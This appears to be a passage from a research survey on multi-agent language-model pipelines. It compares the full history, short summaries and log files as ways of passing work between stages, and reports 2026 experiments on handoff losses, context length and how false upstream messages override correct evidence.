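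A message sent in advance can need to be large even when the later question is simple. Suppose a later stage might need any one entry from a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries. A message sent before the stage asks has to grow in proportion to the table to be reliable. If the stage can ask first, it needs only ten bits to identify the entry and gets the answer in one bit. This is a good argument for keeping the full record searchable, even if no stage reads all of it.

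Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction service on a list of 15,000 items. They told the service that its output would be used only to check whether an item was on the list. The resulting answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter (a compact data structure for such checks) of the same size did far better. A control experiment traced the errors to the compaction. However, a long list of arbitrary items is about the hardest thing for a summariser to preserve, and a later stage's needs are usually easier to predict.

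Ao and colleagues show that the best summary for immediate use can make it hard to recover from a wrong answer. Suppose a summary has room for ten bits. It can list which of ten resources are free, or it can give the location of one backup among 1,024 places. If only one request in 22 needs the backup, the first summary gives the wrong answer less than 5% of the time, but finding the backup can then take 1,023 checks. The second is wrong at first almost half the time, but one check always corrects the error. If the system can reopen the full source with reasonable effort, most of this problem goes away, since it would need to do so only for the rare request.

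### The assumption of a perfect reader

All these proofs compare the best possible use of the record with the best possible use of the summary. Tran and Kiela state explicitly that their result holds under "perfect context utilization", which means that the model extracts all the information in a long context.

Real readers fall short of this, and for them processing can help. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a measure that depends on who is reading, called usable information, which it credits to Xu and colleagues. Encrypted text, the standard example, holds as much information as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Decrypting the text adds no information in the ordinary sense but makes it far more useful. Similarly, a clear one-page summary could be worth more to a model than the 200 pages it summarizes.

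Chu and Shen saw a mild case of this. They sent Qwen3.5-27B a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compressed code, and it answered 22 of 25 lookups correctly. With the same information and eight times the allowance for reasoning, it got all 25 right.

The assumption matters even more when an entry is false. An ideal reader knows how often the first stage misidentifies people and weights its entry accordingly, so one more entry can't do harm on average, even though some entries are false. The inequality doesn't apply to a model that takes the entry at face value, so that model may do worse with the entry than without it.

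Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require several linked facts. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and two Gemini 2.5 models, and gave every system the same limit on reasoning tokens. In their sequential design, a planner split the question into steps, workers took the steps in turn and passed messages forward, and an aggregator wrote the answer.

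| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent, average accuracy (%) | Sequential system, average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 |

The single agent did worse only at the lowest limit, which left too little room for useful reasoning. Other designs came closer. Debate, in which two agents answer and then criticise each other, averaged 42.0% at the highest limit.

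Individual MuSiQue answers support the idea that handoffs lose information. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential system got wrong. In 23 of them, the correct answer appeared in the sequential system's reasoning but not in its final output. The single agent made the same kind of error in 9 of the 72 questions that only the sequential system got right. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of visibility, because the sequential system also divided its reasoning allowance among the workers.

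The researchers then deliberately damaged the context, using Qwen3-30B. When they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the single agent still did better than the sequential system. At 70%, the sequential system did better. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead but never reversed it. So the single agent's advantage depends on how well it can use its context, as Tran and Kiela predicted. But random damage is a poor substitute for length, and their theory gives no way to calculate how long a record must get before a handoff works better.

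### Putting a price on length and on handoffs

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, supply that calculation. They treat a task as a chain of *L* steps, all of which have to succeed. A step with context load *c* fails with probability ε(*c*), which never falls as *c* grows. Its log-loss is

*g*(*c*) = −log(1 − ε(*c*)).

If the steps fail independently given their loads, the chance that they all succeed is the product of their individual chances of success. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the steps' log-losses add up to a total *G*, and the task succeeds with probability e^(−*G*).

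A single agent starts with a task of *c*₀ tokens and adds *k* tokens at each step, so step *t* has a load of *c*₀ + *kt*. Its total is

*G* = *g*(*c*₀ + *k*) + *g*(*c*₀ + 2*k*) + … + *g*(*c*₀ + *Lk*).

The alternative is to start a fresh agent every *m* steps. Each new agent reads the task and a summary of *s* tokens from the previous agent, so the load at its *i*-th step is *c*₀ + *s* + *ki*. But each handoff adds a fixed log-loss *h* from the information the summary leaves out.

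The paper presents this as a comparison between one agent and several, but it also applies to visibility rules. If every stage reads the full history, the load grows as it does for a single agent, according to the token formula given earlier. Dividing the work into stages lowers the load only if later stages also read less.

Anchan and Sen illustrate the model with an agent that works through a ledger, one transaction per step. They chose these values to be plausible and did not measure them:

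- *c*₀ = 1,000 tokens, *k* = 400 and *s* = 300
- *g*(*c*) = 0.002 + 0.000005*c*
- *h* = 0.02

With one growing context, step *t* has a log-loss of 0.007 + 0.002*t*. Over 20 steps, the total is 20 × 0.007 + 0.002 × 210 = 0.56.

With four agents of five steps each, the first agent's log-loss is 5 × 0.007 + 0.002 × 15 = 0.065. For each later agent, the summary raises the constant from 0.007 to 0.0085, so the five steps total 0.0725, and the handoff adds 0.02 to make 0.0925. The total for all four agents is 0.065 + 3 × 0.0925 = 0.3425.

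| Steps | One growing context | Four agents of five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.065 | 0.0650 |
| 6–10 | 0.115 | 0.0925 |
| 11–15 | 0.165 | 0.0925 |
| 16–20 | 0.215 | 0.0925 |
| Total log-loss | 0.560 | 0.3425 |
| Chance that every step succeeds | about 57% | about 71% |

With these numbers, the four agents would still have a lower total log-loss than a single agent if each handoff added as much as 0.09, more than four times the assumed value. But using a fresh agent for every transaction would require 19 handoffs and give a total log-loss of about 0.59, slightly worse than never handing off. That arrangement does better than a single agent only when there are at least 22 transactions.

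When *g* rises linearly with slope λ, the best number of steps per agent on a long task is roughly √(2*h*/λ*k*), which is 4.5 here. The best turn is shorter when the handoff penalty *h* is smaller or the context grows faster. The summary reaches its ideal length when the information saved by another token is worth no more than the burden of reading that token.

If *g* is flat, a long context does no harm, so every handoff is a pure loss and the single agent is never worse. Tran and Kiela, and Ao and colleagues, reached this conclusion for an ideal reader. Anchan and Sen therefore argue that the two sides proved theorems about different readers. Whether to hand over a summary then depends on how fast a given model gets worse on a given task as its context grows, which has to be measured.

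That measurement depends on what counts as a mistake. In a pilot, Anchan and Sen placed irrelevant text before arithmetic problems and gave them to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model gave the wrong number in 5.5% of replies at about 100 tokens and 6.0% at about 63,000, with no clear trend in between. But the share of replies without the required answer line rose from 0 to 25.5%. Of the 51 replies without that line at the longest setting, 47 had the right number, but a pipeline that reads the line automatically would have failed on all 51.

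### The ledger test

The main experiment used the same model on ledgers that started with a balance of 50,000. Some transactions refer to earlier ones only by an identifier. A "release", for example, returns money held three to twelve steps earlier, and the agent has to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note. Filler text brought each transaction to about 400 tokens.

One system kept a single conversation and made one call per transaction. The other started a fresh agent every five transactions and gave it a note of about 300 tokens, meant to include the balance, all open holds and the last twelve amounts. Both had the same token allowance per step.

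The model got 2.7% of steps wrong when the context was under 2,000 tokens and 71% wrong when it was over 36,000. In this task, unlike in the pilot, every step depended on the earlier material.

To estimate how much is lost in a handoff, Anchan and Sen ran twelve transactions and then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once starting from a note. The error rate was 5.2% in the same conversation and 2.0% from the note, because the note made the context shorter. After adjusting for load, they estimate that the loss from the note itself was 0.036 nats per handoff, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so the true loss might be zero.

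Based on these measurements, the model predicted that fresh agents would start to do better at 10 transactions (uncertainty range 6 to 27). Anchan and Sen ran 100 ledgers at each of three depths. A run counted as a success if every scored step was right and every note carried the balance forward unchanged.

| Transactions | One context, predicted (%) | One context, observed (%) | Fresh agents, predicted (%) | Fresh agents, observed (%) |
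|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46 | 50 | 61 | 69 |
| 50 | 1 | 6 | 27 | 24 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |

The fresh agents outperformed the single context at every depth tested, and every prediction was within 9 percentage points of the result. Nobody has observed the crossover, because the predicted crossover is at 10 transactions and the shortest ledgers had 20. A run with five or eight transactions, where the single context should win or tie, would be a stricter test of the model.

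The table's predictions for the fresh agents are more impressive than those for the single context, because none of the fresh agents' runs went into the calculation. The researchers derived the single-context curve from the same runs they used it to predict. They also settled their method of analysis after all the runs had finished. They matched the systems per step but not in total. At 20 transactions, the fresh agents generated about twice as many tokens as the single context, mostly in their notes. At 100, the two generated about the same number, but the single context had read ten times as much input.

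### Errors that affect later steps

For shared pools, the model's main gap is its assumption that steps fail independently given their load, which leaves out false entries that corrupt later steps. This has a limited effect on the success rates above, since a run counts as failed after its first mistake. But the model can't represent a later stage repairing an early mistake, or the difference between a mistake that spoils one entry and one that spoils ten. It also treats all the text in a context as load, so a false premise has no more effect than filler of the same length.

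This affects where a designer would put a check. In the model, a check removes the most log-loss where steps fail most often, which is near the end when the context keeps growing. In the Tarn Optics example, the useful place was right after stage 1, when the context was shortest. Models of error spread based on Markov chains or matrices are built to handle this kind of dependence between steps.

Some of the rise in the measured curve, from 2.7% to 71%, may come from wrong entries rather than length. As a ledger gets longer, the context gains mistakes as well as tokens, and Anchan and Sen note that a model's earlier mistakes can make further ones more likely.

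Anchan and Sen's own data include an example of one error causing others. Some transactions charge a percentage fee on the current balance, so a wrong balance makes the fee wrong even if the agent calculates it correctly. They therefore left these steps out of the curve and the predictions. Among the fresh agents, whose contexts stayed short, the failure rate on fees rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth. Of the fees after the fiftieth transaction, the agents got 3 of 55 wrong when the preceding balance was correct and 283 of 340 wrong when it was not. Starting each agent with a clean context kept the load down, but the notes still passed on the wrong balance.

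## Experiments that vary how much earlier work a stage sees

A real model may do better with less than the full record, although an ideal reader would lose nothing by reading all of it. Several experiments from 2026 test this by keeping the models and task fixed while varying how much earlier text a stage receives. Some compare rules for what each stage of a pipeline can see. Others interrupt an agent partway through a task and have a second model take over, which is a single large handoff.

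### The full history or only the last output

*Agent Capsules* (Ray, 2026) reports the closest test of full-history against predecessor-only reading. The paper describes software that arranges agents in groups and runs pipelines of them with fewer tokens. In one mode, each agent makes its own call and receives the outputs of all the agents before it. Ray compared this with passing on only the output of the agent immediately before.

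The test used three pipelines: a due diligence report on a company, a code review, and a long research chain of eight agents in groups of four, three and one. All three ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the long chain also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

| Pipeline and model | Full history | Predecessor only | Change | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due diligence, Sonnet | 0.788 | 0.821 | +0.033 | 0.030 |
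| Code review, Sonnet | 0.858 | 0.829 | −0.029 | 0.030 |
| Long chain, Sonnet | 0.715 | 0.713 | −0.002 | 0.065 |
| Long chain, Haiku | 0.673 | 0.762 | +0.089 | 0.065 |

Each score is the average of seven runs, which another model scored from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the first two pipelines and GPT-4o judged the long chain. To find the smallest difference each judge could detect, Ray had it score the same prepared outputs seven times and measured how much the scores varied. By this standard, predecessor-only reading did better in two comparisons and made no clear difference in the other two, so Ray made it the default.

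The standard is too lenient, though, because it covers only the judge's inconsistency and ignores differences in the reports a pipeline writes from run to run. In another test, Ray restructured the prompts for caching without changing their content or its order, and the scores for due diligence and code review rose by 0.044 and 0.061. Ray counts this as a real improvement. But if scores can change that much when the text stays the same, a gain of 0.033 may well be noise.

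The rule can also change little in the due diligence pipeline, because each group has two agents and the second has only one earlier output to read under either setting. Unless the setting also affects what passes between groups, both versions sent the agents the same text.

The Haiku result is therefore the best remaining evidence for reading less, though it comes from one model on one pipeline. Ray suggests that the accumulated text is noise that a smaller model has to work through, which fits the idea from the attention and handoff model that long contexts hurt some models more than others.

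Predecessor-only reading cut the long chain's tokens by only 2.8% with Sonnet and 2.0% with Haiku, whereas it more than halved the total in the earlier six-stage example. Ray attributes the small saving to the four tool-using agents in the first group, which mostly read tool output that the setting doesn't remove. The experiment therefore mainly tested the removal of earlier agents' prose. A chain that passes only prose would probably save more.

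The judges scored the reports on factual completeness, depth of reasoning and coherence, but didn't check them against sources. A report about the wrong Martin Hale could score well on all three, so the scores can't show whether the full history spread more errors.

### Reports instead of the work behind them

A pool can hold everything a stage did or only its finished output. In *RobotUse*, Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) compared two systems that differ in roughly this way. They built an agent that controls a robot arm. A main agent sets a subgoal, such as picking up a box. A subagent with its own context studies the camera images, tries grasps and corrects them, then returns a report with the outcome, the reason for it, the current image and any unresolved problems. The main agent keeps all its instructions and all the reports but never sees the detailed attempts.

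In the other condition, one agent did all this work in a single conversation, with the same model (Gemini 3.8 Flash), tools and role instructions. Both systems attempted each of 40 simulated tabletop tasks three times.

| | Subagent reports | One continuous context |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes completed | 54 of 120 (45.0%) | 49 of 120 (40.8%) |
| Model calls per episode | 41.6 | 41.1 |
| Average input per call (tokens) | 13,070 | 55,010 |
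| Total tokens per episode | 596,800 | 2,909,000 |
| API cost per episode | $0.51 | $1.22 |

The continuous context used 4.9 times as many tokens for almost the same number of calls, so nearly all of the difference came from rereading. Reports succeeded in only five more episodes. Treating the episodes as independent gives a 95% interval of about −8 to +17 percentage points for the advantage of reports, so the improvement in success isn't well established, though the token saving is.

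Short reports may do less harm in robot tasks than in most other tasks, because the main agent can look at the current image if a report leaves out where an object ended up. An agent that has to remember which of two people a source described has no such image to check.

### When another model takes over

Coding agents leave two records of their work, the files they edited and the trajectory of reasoning, commands and results that led to those edits. Researchers can therefore remove the trajectory while keeping the edited files.

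Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, did this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems in which automatic tests decide whether a fix works. One model started each task, and a second took over at one of seven points. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The second model always inherited the edited files, and received one of the following:

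- the full trajectory
- a summary by the outgoing model
- a summary that the incoming model wrote after reading the trajectory, which it then worked from alone
- no trajectory, just the task and a message that an earlier agent had worked on it

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. It covers only tasks that were still running at the switch, so the scores for a model working alone differ between columns.

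| | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Summary by outgoing model | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Summary by incoming model | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 80.4 |
| No trajectory | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| Weaker model alone | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |

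When the stronger model took over, dropping the trajectory raised the success rate by 3.1 points for Claude and 12.2 for GPT, compared with passing on all of it. When the weaker model took over, dropping it lowered the rate by 4.7 and 5.6 points. All four 95% intervals exclude zero.

Even without the trajectory, the stronger models did worse than when they worked alone, by 6.8 points for Opus and 4.0 for Sol. They still had the weaker model's edits, which may have steered them towards a bad fix. A run that passed Haiku's full trajectory to Opus cost $1.61 on average. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus would have solved more tasks and cost $0.90, including Haiku's attempt.

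The weaker models, by contrast, seem to have relied on the stronger model's account of what it had done. Without a trajectory, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as it did with Opus's summary, and Luna took twice as many as with Sol's. Ganz and colleagues attribute the extra steps to reconstructing the missing context.

Taking over with the full trajectory may work better in web research than in coding. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, Sol took over from Luna with the full trajectory and recovered 96% of the accuracy gap between them, compared with 36% in the coding tasks. Luna's searches seem to have helped, since Sol needed about three fewer calls than when it started from scratch. But Ganz and colleagues didn't test a dropped trajectory or a summary on these questions, so it's unclear whether Sol would have done as well without the full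 trajectory.

### Would a warning be enough?

In the coding experiment, the full trajectory appeared in the conversation as if the incoming model had written it. Ganz and colleagues therefore also tried telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work. This may have helped a little, as its success rate rose from 69.3% to 70.5%, but removing the trajectory raised the rate further, to 72.1%.

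*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports a similar problem in a stage that works out what a user wants from a conversation. The main design gave this stage only the user's messages. When the researchers let it read the assistant's replies as well, its description of the task drifted towards the assistant's reasoning, even when told to act as an independent reviewer. With the replies included, splitting the analysis into two steps did worse than a single pass on maths and coding tasks. The extra stage helped only when it did not see the replies. This supports Cognition's decision to give its code reviewer a clean context, although the task is different.

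### Putting the record in a file

In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took a middle course between placing the full record in the prompt and deleting it. They saved the trajectory as a log file that the incoming model could search with ordinary commands. The model started a new session with the task, the file's location and a suggestion to look at the latest entries first. The model itself chose which parts to read, and the whole record stayed available.

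The weaker model was Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a workstation. It either handed work to GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol or took over from them. The handoffs took place 30% or 75% of the way through the first model's original run. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which covers varied command-line work, and DeepSWE v1.1, which covers long software projects. The table averages the four success rates for each pair.

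| Handoff | Trajectory in the prompt (%) | Trajectory in a log file (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen to GLM | 60.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen to Kimi | 58.9 | 69.1 |
| Qwen to Sol | 74.3 | 78.4 |
| GLM to Qwen | 71.2 | 67.6 |
| Kimi to Qwen | 78.4 | 72.5 |
| Sol to Qwen | 67.1 | 67.8 |

When a stronger model took over, the log file gave a higher success rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons and tied in another. It was usually cheaper too. In the late DeepSWE handoffs from Qwen to Kimi, for instance, success rose from 37.2% to 50.4% and the average cost fell from $5.76 to $2.52. When Qwen took over from GLM or Kimi, it did better with the trajectory in its prompt in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other.

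No option was clearly best for handoffs from Sol to Qwen. Li and colleagues suggest this is because Sol's full reasoning is hidden, so Qwen received commands and results with less explanation of why Sol had chosen them. This explanation is plausible but untested. Two of the four differences for this pair are also only one or two tasks out of 113.

The log file both shortens the prompt and presents the earlier work as a document instead of as the model's own conversation. Either change could explain why the stronger models did better with it.

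### A study in which the record helped

KC and Budathoki's *Handoff Debt* (2026) appears to contradict the finding that a stronger model does better without the trajectory. They also interrupted agents on SWE-bench Verified and kept the edited files, but all three models that took over did better with the trajectory.

In their main experiment, the outgoing model, Qwen3.6-27B, worked on 75 problems. Another model could take over after the first edit, after the first test result, or after the first edit that followed a failed test, which gave 181 takeover points in total. At each point, every incoming model started once with the files alone, once with the raw trajectory and once with each of two kinds of notes.

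| Incoming model | Files only (%) | Files and trajectory (%) | Files and structured notes (%) | Change in steps with trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4 | 52.5 | 50.8 | −59% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.5 | 49.2 | 43.6 | −57% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 34.3 | 49.2 | 44.8 | −58% |

With the trajectory included, the first prompt was about twelve times as long, at a median of 87,000 characters compared with 7,200. The total number of prompt tokens still fell by at least half, because the incoming model had less to rediscover.

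Part of the benefit came from seeing failed attempts. After a failed test, the best gain over files alone was 12.9 points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral. The edited files show the current code but not which fixes the first agent had already tried or which test those fixes had failed.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict, most obviously in the gap in ability between the models. Opus and Sol took over from much weaker models, while here Qwen handed over to itself or to other open-weight models of roughly its own size. KC and Budathoki also labelled the trajectory as history and told the incoming model to verify it, but Opus benefited only slightly from the warning, which suggests that labelling explains only part of the difference. Finally, in 61 of the 181 cases the files already contained a correct fix, and a trajectory that included a passing test could have stopped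 the next model from changing them.

### When later stages need early details

In the coding experiments, a stage that lost the trajectory still had the files and the task. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) removed the task too, splitting maths problems into short pipelines in which each stage received only the previous stage's output. It then ran the same pipelines with the original problem added to every stage's prompt. The experiment covered 21 open-weight models and 200 problems each from MATH-500 and GSM-Hard.

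The largest loss was for Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500. It solved 15.0% of the problems when each stage read only its predecessor's output and 55.5% when every stage could also see the problem. A single call for the whole problem solved 79.5%, so letting every stage see the problem recovered much, but not all, of the loss. The newer Gemma 4 12B lost 37.0 points when later stages couldn't see the problem.

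The researchers also tested whether the extra text helped regardless of its content. On GSM-Hard, they gave three models a version of the problem with nearly every word replaced by a blank, and none improved. Showing the models half of the problem barely helped either.

Much of the loss depended on how one instruction was worded. Gemma 3 12B lost 36.5 points in a three-stage pipeline when the first stage had to list "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". The loss fell to 7.0 points when the instruction also asked for every relationship between the quantities. A list with 12 apples and 5 boxes is no use to the next stage if it leaves out whether there are 12 apples in each box or 12 in total.

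It also mattered which stage got the problem back. In a pipeline where one stage condensed its output too much, showing the problem to the next stage recovered 23.5 of a possible 25.0 points for Gemma 3 12B. Showing it to the previous stage instead lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. All seven models tested showed this pattern on MATH-500. Designers who can restore an early entry at only one stage should therefore choose a stage after the loss, which can use the entry directly.

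Predecessor-only reading did little harm in Ray's pipelines because, by Ray's account, every call repeats the task, and agents with tools can look things up again. When Bu and colleagues' stages saw only the previous output, they could neither see the task nor look things up. The cybersecurity pipeline that lost its client's profile was closer to Bu and colleagues' setup.

Identifying what a later stage needs can be much harder when an agent acts over many steps. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) tested agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agents succeeded in 56.7% of runs with their full history and 22.0% when a simple rule deleted old messages. Keeping the agent's plan, or showing it again later, didn't close the gap. An agent looking for a mug, for example, needs to know which cupboards it has already opened, which a plan written at the start can't include.

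### Summaries of evidence and summaries of summaries

Some conclusions can be reached only by combining evidence from several stages. To study this, Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules, such as a button that works only after two dials match the lamps. An agent plays one "life" at a time and scores from 0 to 5 according to how far it gets. The starting position changes with every life, so knowing the rules helps in later lives, but repeating a successful sequence of moves does not. Agents given the rules in a 300-character note almost always win, so the length limit leaves enough room for everything they need.

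Liu compared four ways of carrying experience across eight lives. The scores are averages over the last four lives for GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten games where it lost most through handoffs.

| What the player of each new life can read | Score |
|---|---|
| Its own full history (one agent plays all eight lives) | 4.24 |
| The full record of earlier lives (a new agent each time) | 4.29 |
| A 300-character note written from the full record | 3.47 |
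| A 300-character note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |

Changing the agent did not lower scores, so a new agent could use the full record as well as the agent that had produced it. One round of summarising lowered scores by about 0.8 points. Writing each note from the previous note lowered them by another 1.8 points, or 70% of the total loss. This share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model that also gained less from the full record when it wrote summaries.

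These figures probably overstate the loss, because Liu chose the games in which each model had lost the most, and some of those results will have been bad luck. Over all 56 games, Sol scored 3.77 with notes based on earlier notes, 4.16 with notes based on the full record and 4.41 with its own history. Writing notes from the full record therefore recovered about 61% of the loss, which was much smaller than in the chosen games.

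Liu's explanation is that a writer can pass on only what it has worked out. Suppose a lamp blinks in one life and the player hasn't worked out why. It has little reason to use part of a short note on the lamp, so a later player who sees the lamp blink under different conditions has nothing to compare it with. Asking for better notes barely helped. With the same 300 characters, Sol scored 1.98 when Liu told it to revise the previous note and 1.57 when it had to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Allowing 1,500 characters raised its score to 3.83, presumably because the note then had room for unexplained observations.

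Mistakes in the notes also tended to last. When a note by Sol contained a false statement about a rule, the next note corrected it in 16% of cases and repeated it in 60%. Astra's next note corrected it in 20% of cases and repeated it in 49%. False statements were rare, making up 6% of the facts graded in Sol's late notes and 4% in Astra's, so most of the damage came from rules missing from the notes.

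This was an easy test of reading the full history, because the record was short. A typical game opens with a screen of 187 characters and allows 33 moves. If later screens are about as long, seven lives come to roughly 43,000 characters, or 11,000 tokens. Liu recommends storing the full record separately and showing it to each agent that has to write a summary. Most stages then avoid the long context, but the agents writing summaries still have to read the whole record.

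### Sorting the results

The experiments removed very different things, and their results depend heavily on what the reader still had afterwards.

| Study | Removed from the prompt | Still available | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | Prose from older stages | Task, latest output, tools | Better for Haiku, unclear for Sonnet |
| Lee and colleagues | Images and failed attempts within subgoals | Reports, current image | Far fewer tokens, success unclear |
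| Ganz and colleagues | Weaker model's trajectory | Task, edited files | Better |
| Ganz and colleagues | Stronger model's trajectory | Task, edited files | Worse |
| KC and Budathoki | Similar model's trajectory | Task, edited files | Worse |
| Li and colleagues | Trajectory, moved to a log file | Task, edited files, log | Usually better for stronger readers, mixed for Qwen |
| Bu and colleagues | Original problem | Previous output | Much worse |
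| Mehta and Datta | Old messages | Recent messages | Much worse |
| Liu | Record of earlier lives | Short note | Worse, especially when notes build on notes |

Losses were clearest when the removed information wasn't available to a later stage anywhere else. Removing prose or tool output did less harm when that stage could inspect the scene, open the files or repeat a search. Records of failed attempts fit this pattern less well. They saved similar models from repeating work, but may have drawn stronger models into a weaker model's approach.

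The reader's strength alone can't explain the results. Haiku did better with less history in Ray's long chain, where it had written the history itself, and worse with less in Ganz and colleagues' coding tasks, where Opus had written it. A reader may therefore gain from a better model's record and lose from one by a model no better than itself, although Qwen's success with its own trajectories shows that this isn't a general rule. A cleaner test would keep the reader and the length of the record fixed and change only which model wrote it.

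The studies also seem to disagree about summaries, but they tested them under different conditions. In the coding tasks, where agents made one handoff, kept their files and had no 300-character limit, a summary did about as well as the full trajectory. Liu found a substantial loss from even one round of summarising, in a setup where agents made seven handoffs in a row and passed on only the note.

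For the stronger readers, the harm could come from the length of the inherited record or from its content, and the handoffs from Luna to Sol suggest the content. Replacing Luna's full trajectory with Luna's summary shortened the record but raised Sol's success rate by only 1.3 points, which could be chance. Removing the summary as well raised it by another 10.9 points. A wrong diagnosis of the bug would survive in a short summary and could cause this harm, but success rates don't show which statements Sol relied on.

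## Experiments on one reader given a wrong statement

To tell whether a model relied on a false statement in an earlier output, researchers need to know what the same model would have answered without it. Several experiments test this with a single reader by keeping its task and evidence the same, adding or changing a wrong statement, and comparing the results.

### How a false entry can beat correct evidence

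Unlike an ideal reader, a language model may fail to discount an unreliable message. All the text in its prompt affects the words it predicts next, and nothing forces it to give a source document more weight than a sentence from an earlier stage. The model may also have to link two passages or compare two dates to get an answer from the evidence, while an earlier stage's entry often states an answer in the form the question asks for.

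Suppose stage 2 in the Tarn Optics example had opened the company's history page, which says that its founder studied physics at Aldbourne. The prompt would then have contained both the right university and an entry describing the founder as an architect, and stage 2 could still have searched for the architect.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, measured how often this happens. In their two-stage pipeline, a first model, usually GPT-4o mini, answered a question and explained its reasoning. A second model, the receiver, then got the question, the evidence and the first model's message, and gave the final answer. The evidence was as good as possible, consisting of either the passages needed for the answer or the full description of a database. Because the pipeline has only two stages, it tests the effect of one entry rather than a full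 pool.

The five receivers were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6 Plus. Each answered the same questions with the message and with a neutral placeholder in its place. Message value is accuracy with the message minus accuracy without it. When GPT-4o mini had no evidence of its own on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require linking several passages, the message raised its accuracy from 33.1% to 67.4%, a value of +34.3 points. When it had the evidence, the message lowered its accuracy from 72.9% to 67.2%, a value of −5.7 points.

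Across receivers and benchmarks, the average message value with evidence was −0.6 points (95% interval −4.1 to +3.3). Large gains and losses nearly cancel in that average. To count the losses, Gong and colleagues first ran each receiver three times on the evidence alone and called a question solvable if at least two answers were right. They then counted overrides, cases where the receiver got a solvable question wrong after reading the message.

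| Benchmark | Task | Messages with a wrong answer (%) | Overrides among solvable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Database queries | 61.3 | 93 of 386 (24.1%) |
| HotpotQA | Linking passages | 50.0 | 83 of 859 (9.7%) |
| LBMusique | Linking passages | 43.8 | 69 of 503 (13.7%) |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 18.3 | 23 of 483 (4.8%) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Linking passages | 13.3 | 29 of 436 (6.7%) |
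| All five | | | 297 of 2,667 (11.1%) |

The worst single combination was Kimi on BIRD, with 24 overrides among 75 solvable questions, or 32%.

The overall 11.1% understates the danger of a wrong message, because many of the 2,667 questions came with a correct one. In a separate test on HotpotQA that used only wrong messages, GPT-4o mini lost 17 of the 64 answers it would otherwise have got right (26.6%), DeepSeek lost 10 of 64 (15.6%) and Kimi lost 3 of 70 (4.3%). Kimi did much better than the others on this test but had the highest override rate on BIRD, so a designer can't assume that a model that resists wrong messages on one task will resist them on another.

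### Was it the content of the message?

In 77 of the 82 overrides that Gong and colleagues audited (94%), the receiver gave the specific wrong answer in the message. If the messages had lowered accuracy simply by distracting the receivers, the wrong answers should have been scattered. The audit covered four receivers on HotpotQA and one on LBMusique, but not the database queries, where overrides were most common.

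The researchers also had another model rewrite each message to argue for the opposite conclusion, so right answers became wrong and vice versa. The evidence stayed the same.

| Benchmark and original message | No message (%) | Original message (%) | Reversed message (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, wrong | 57.4 | 37.0 | 66.7 |
| HotpotQA, correct | 90.8 | 96.0 | 57.0 |
| LBMusique, wrong | 11.0 | 8.0 | 50.2 |
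| LBMusique, correct | 68.2 | 90.3 | 50.9 |

The score followed the conclusion in every row. But these rewrites also changed much of the reasoning, so a stricter version edited only the final answer and at most one sentence stating it. On LBMusique, this edit turned 12 of 48 correct answers wrong for GPT-4o mini, 13 of 51 for DeepSeek and 3 of 49 for Kimi. On BIRD, it changed only 1 answer in 113 across the three models. Readers of database queries seem to be misled only when the whole query is wrong.

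Three other explanations did badly.

- **Deference to a colleague.** If the receiver were deferring to a "teammate", a different label should help. GPT-4o mini lost 17 of 64 answers when the message came from a teammate, 16 when it came from an "unverified tool" and 18 when it had no label. It also lost 16 when the prompt said that the evidence took precedence. With the message hidden, it lost one.
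- **Order.** Receivers that answered from the evidence first, and saw the message only afterwards, still gave up correct answers when the message was wrong.
- **A second attempt.** Any review step might change some answers at random. In a control where both versions included the same review step, showing the message on 400 HotpotQA questions turned 34 of GPT-4o mini's correct answers wrong and 14 wrong answers right. All 34 losses came with a wrong message.

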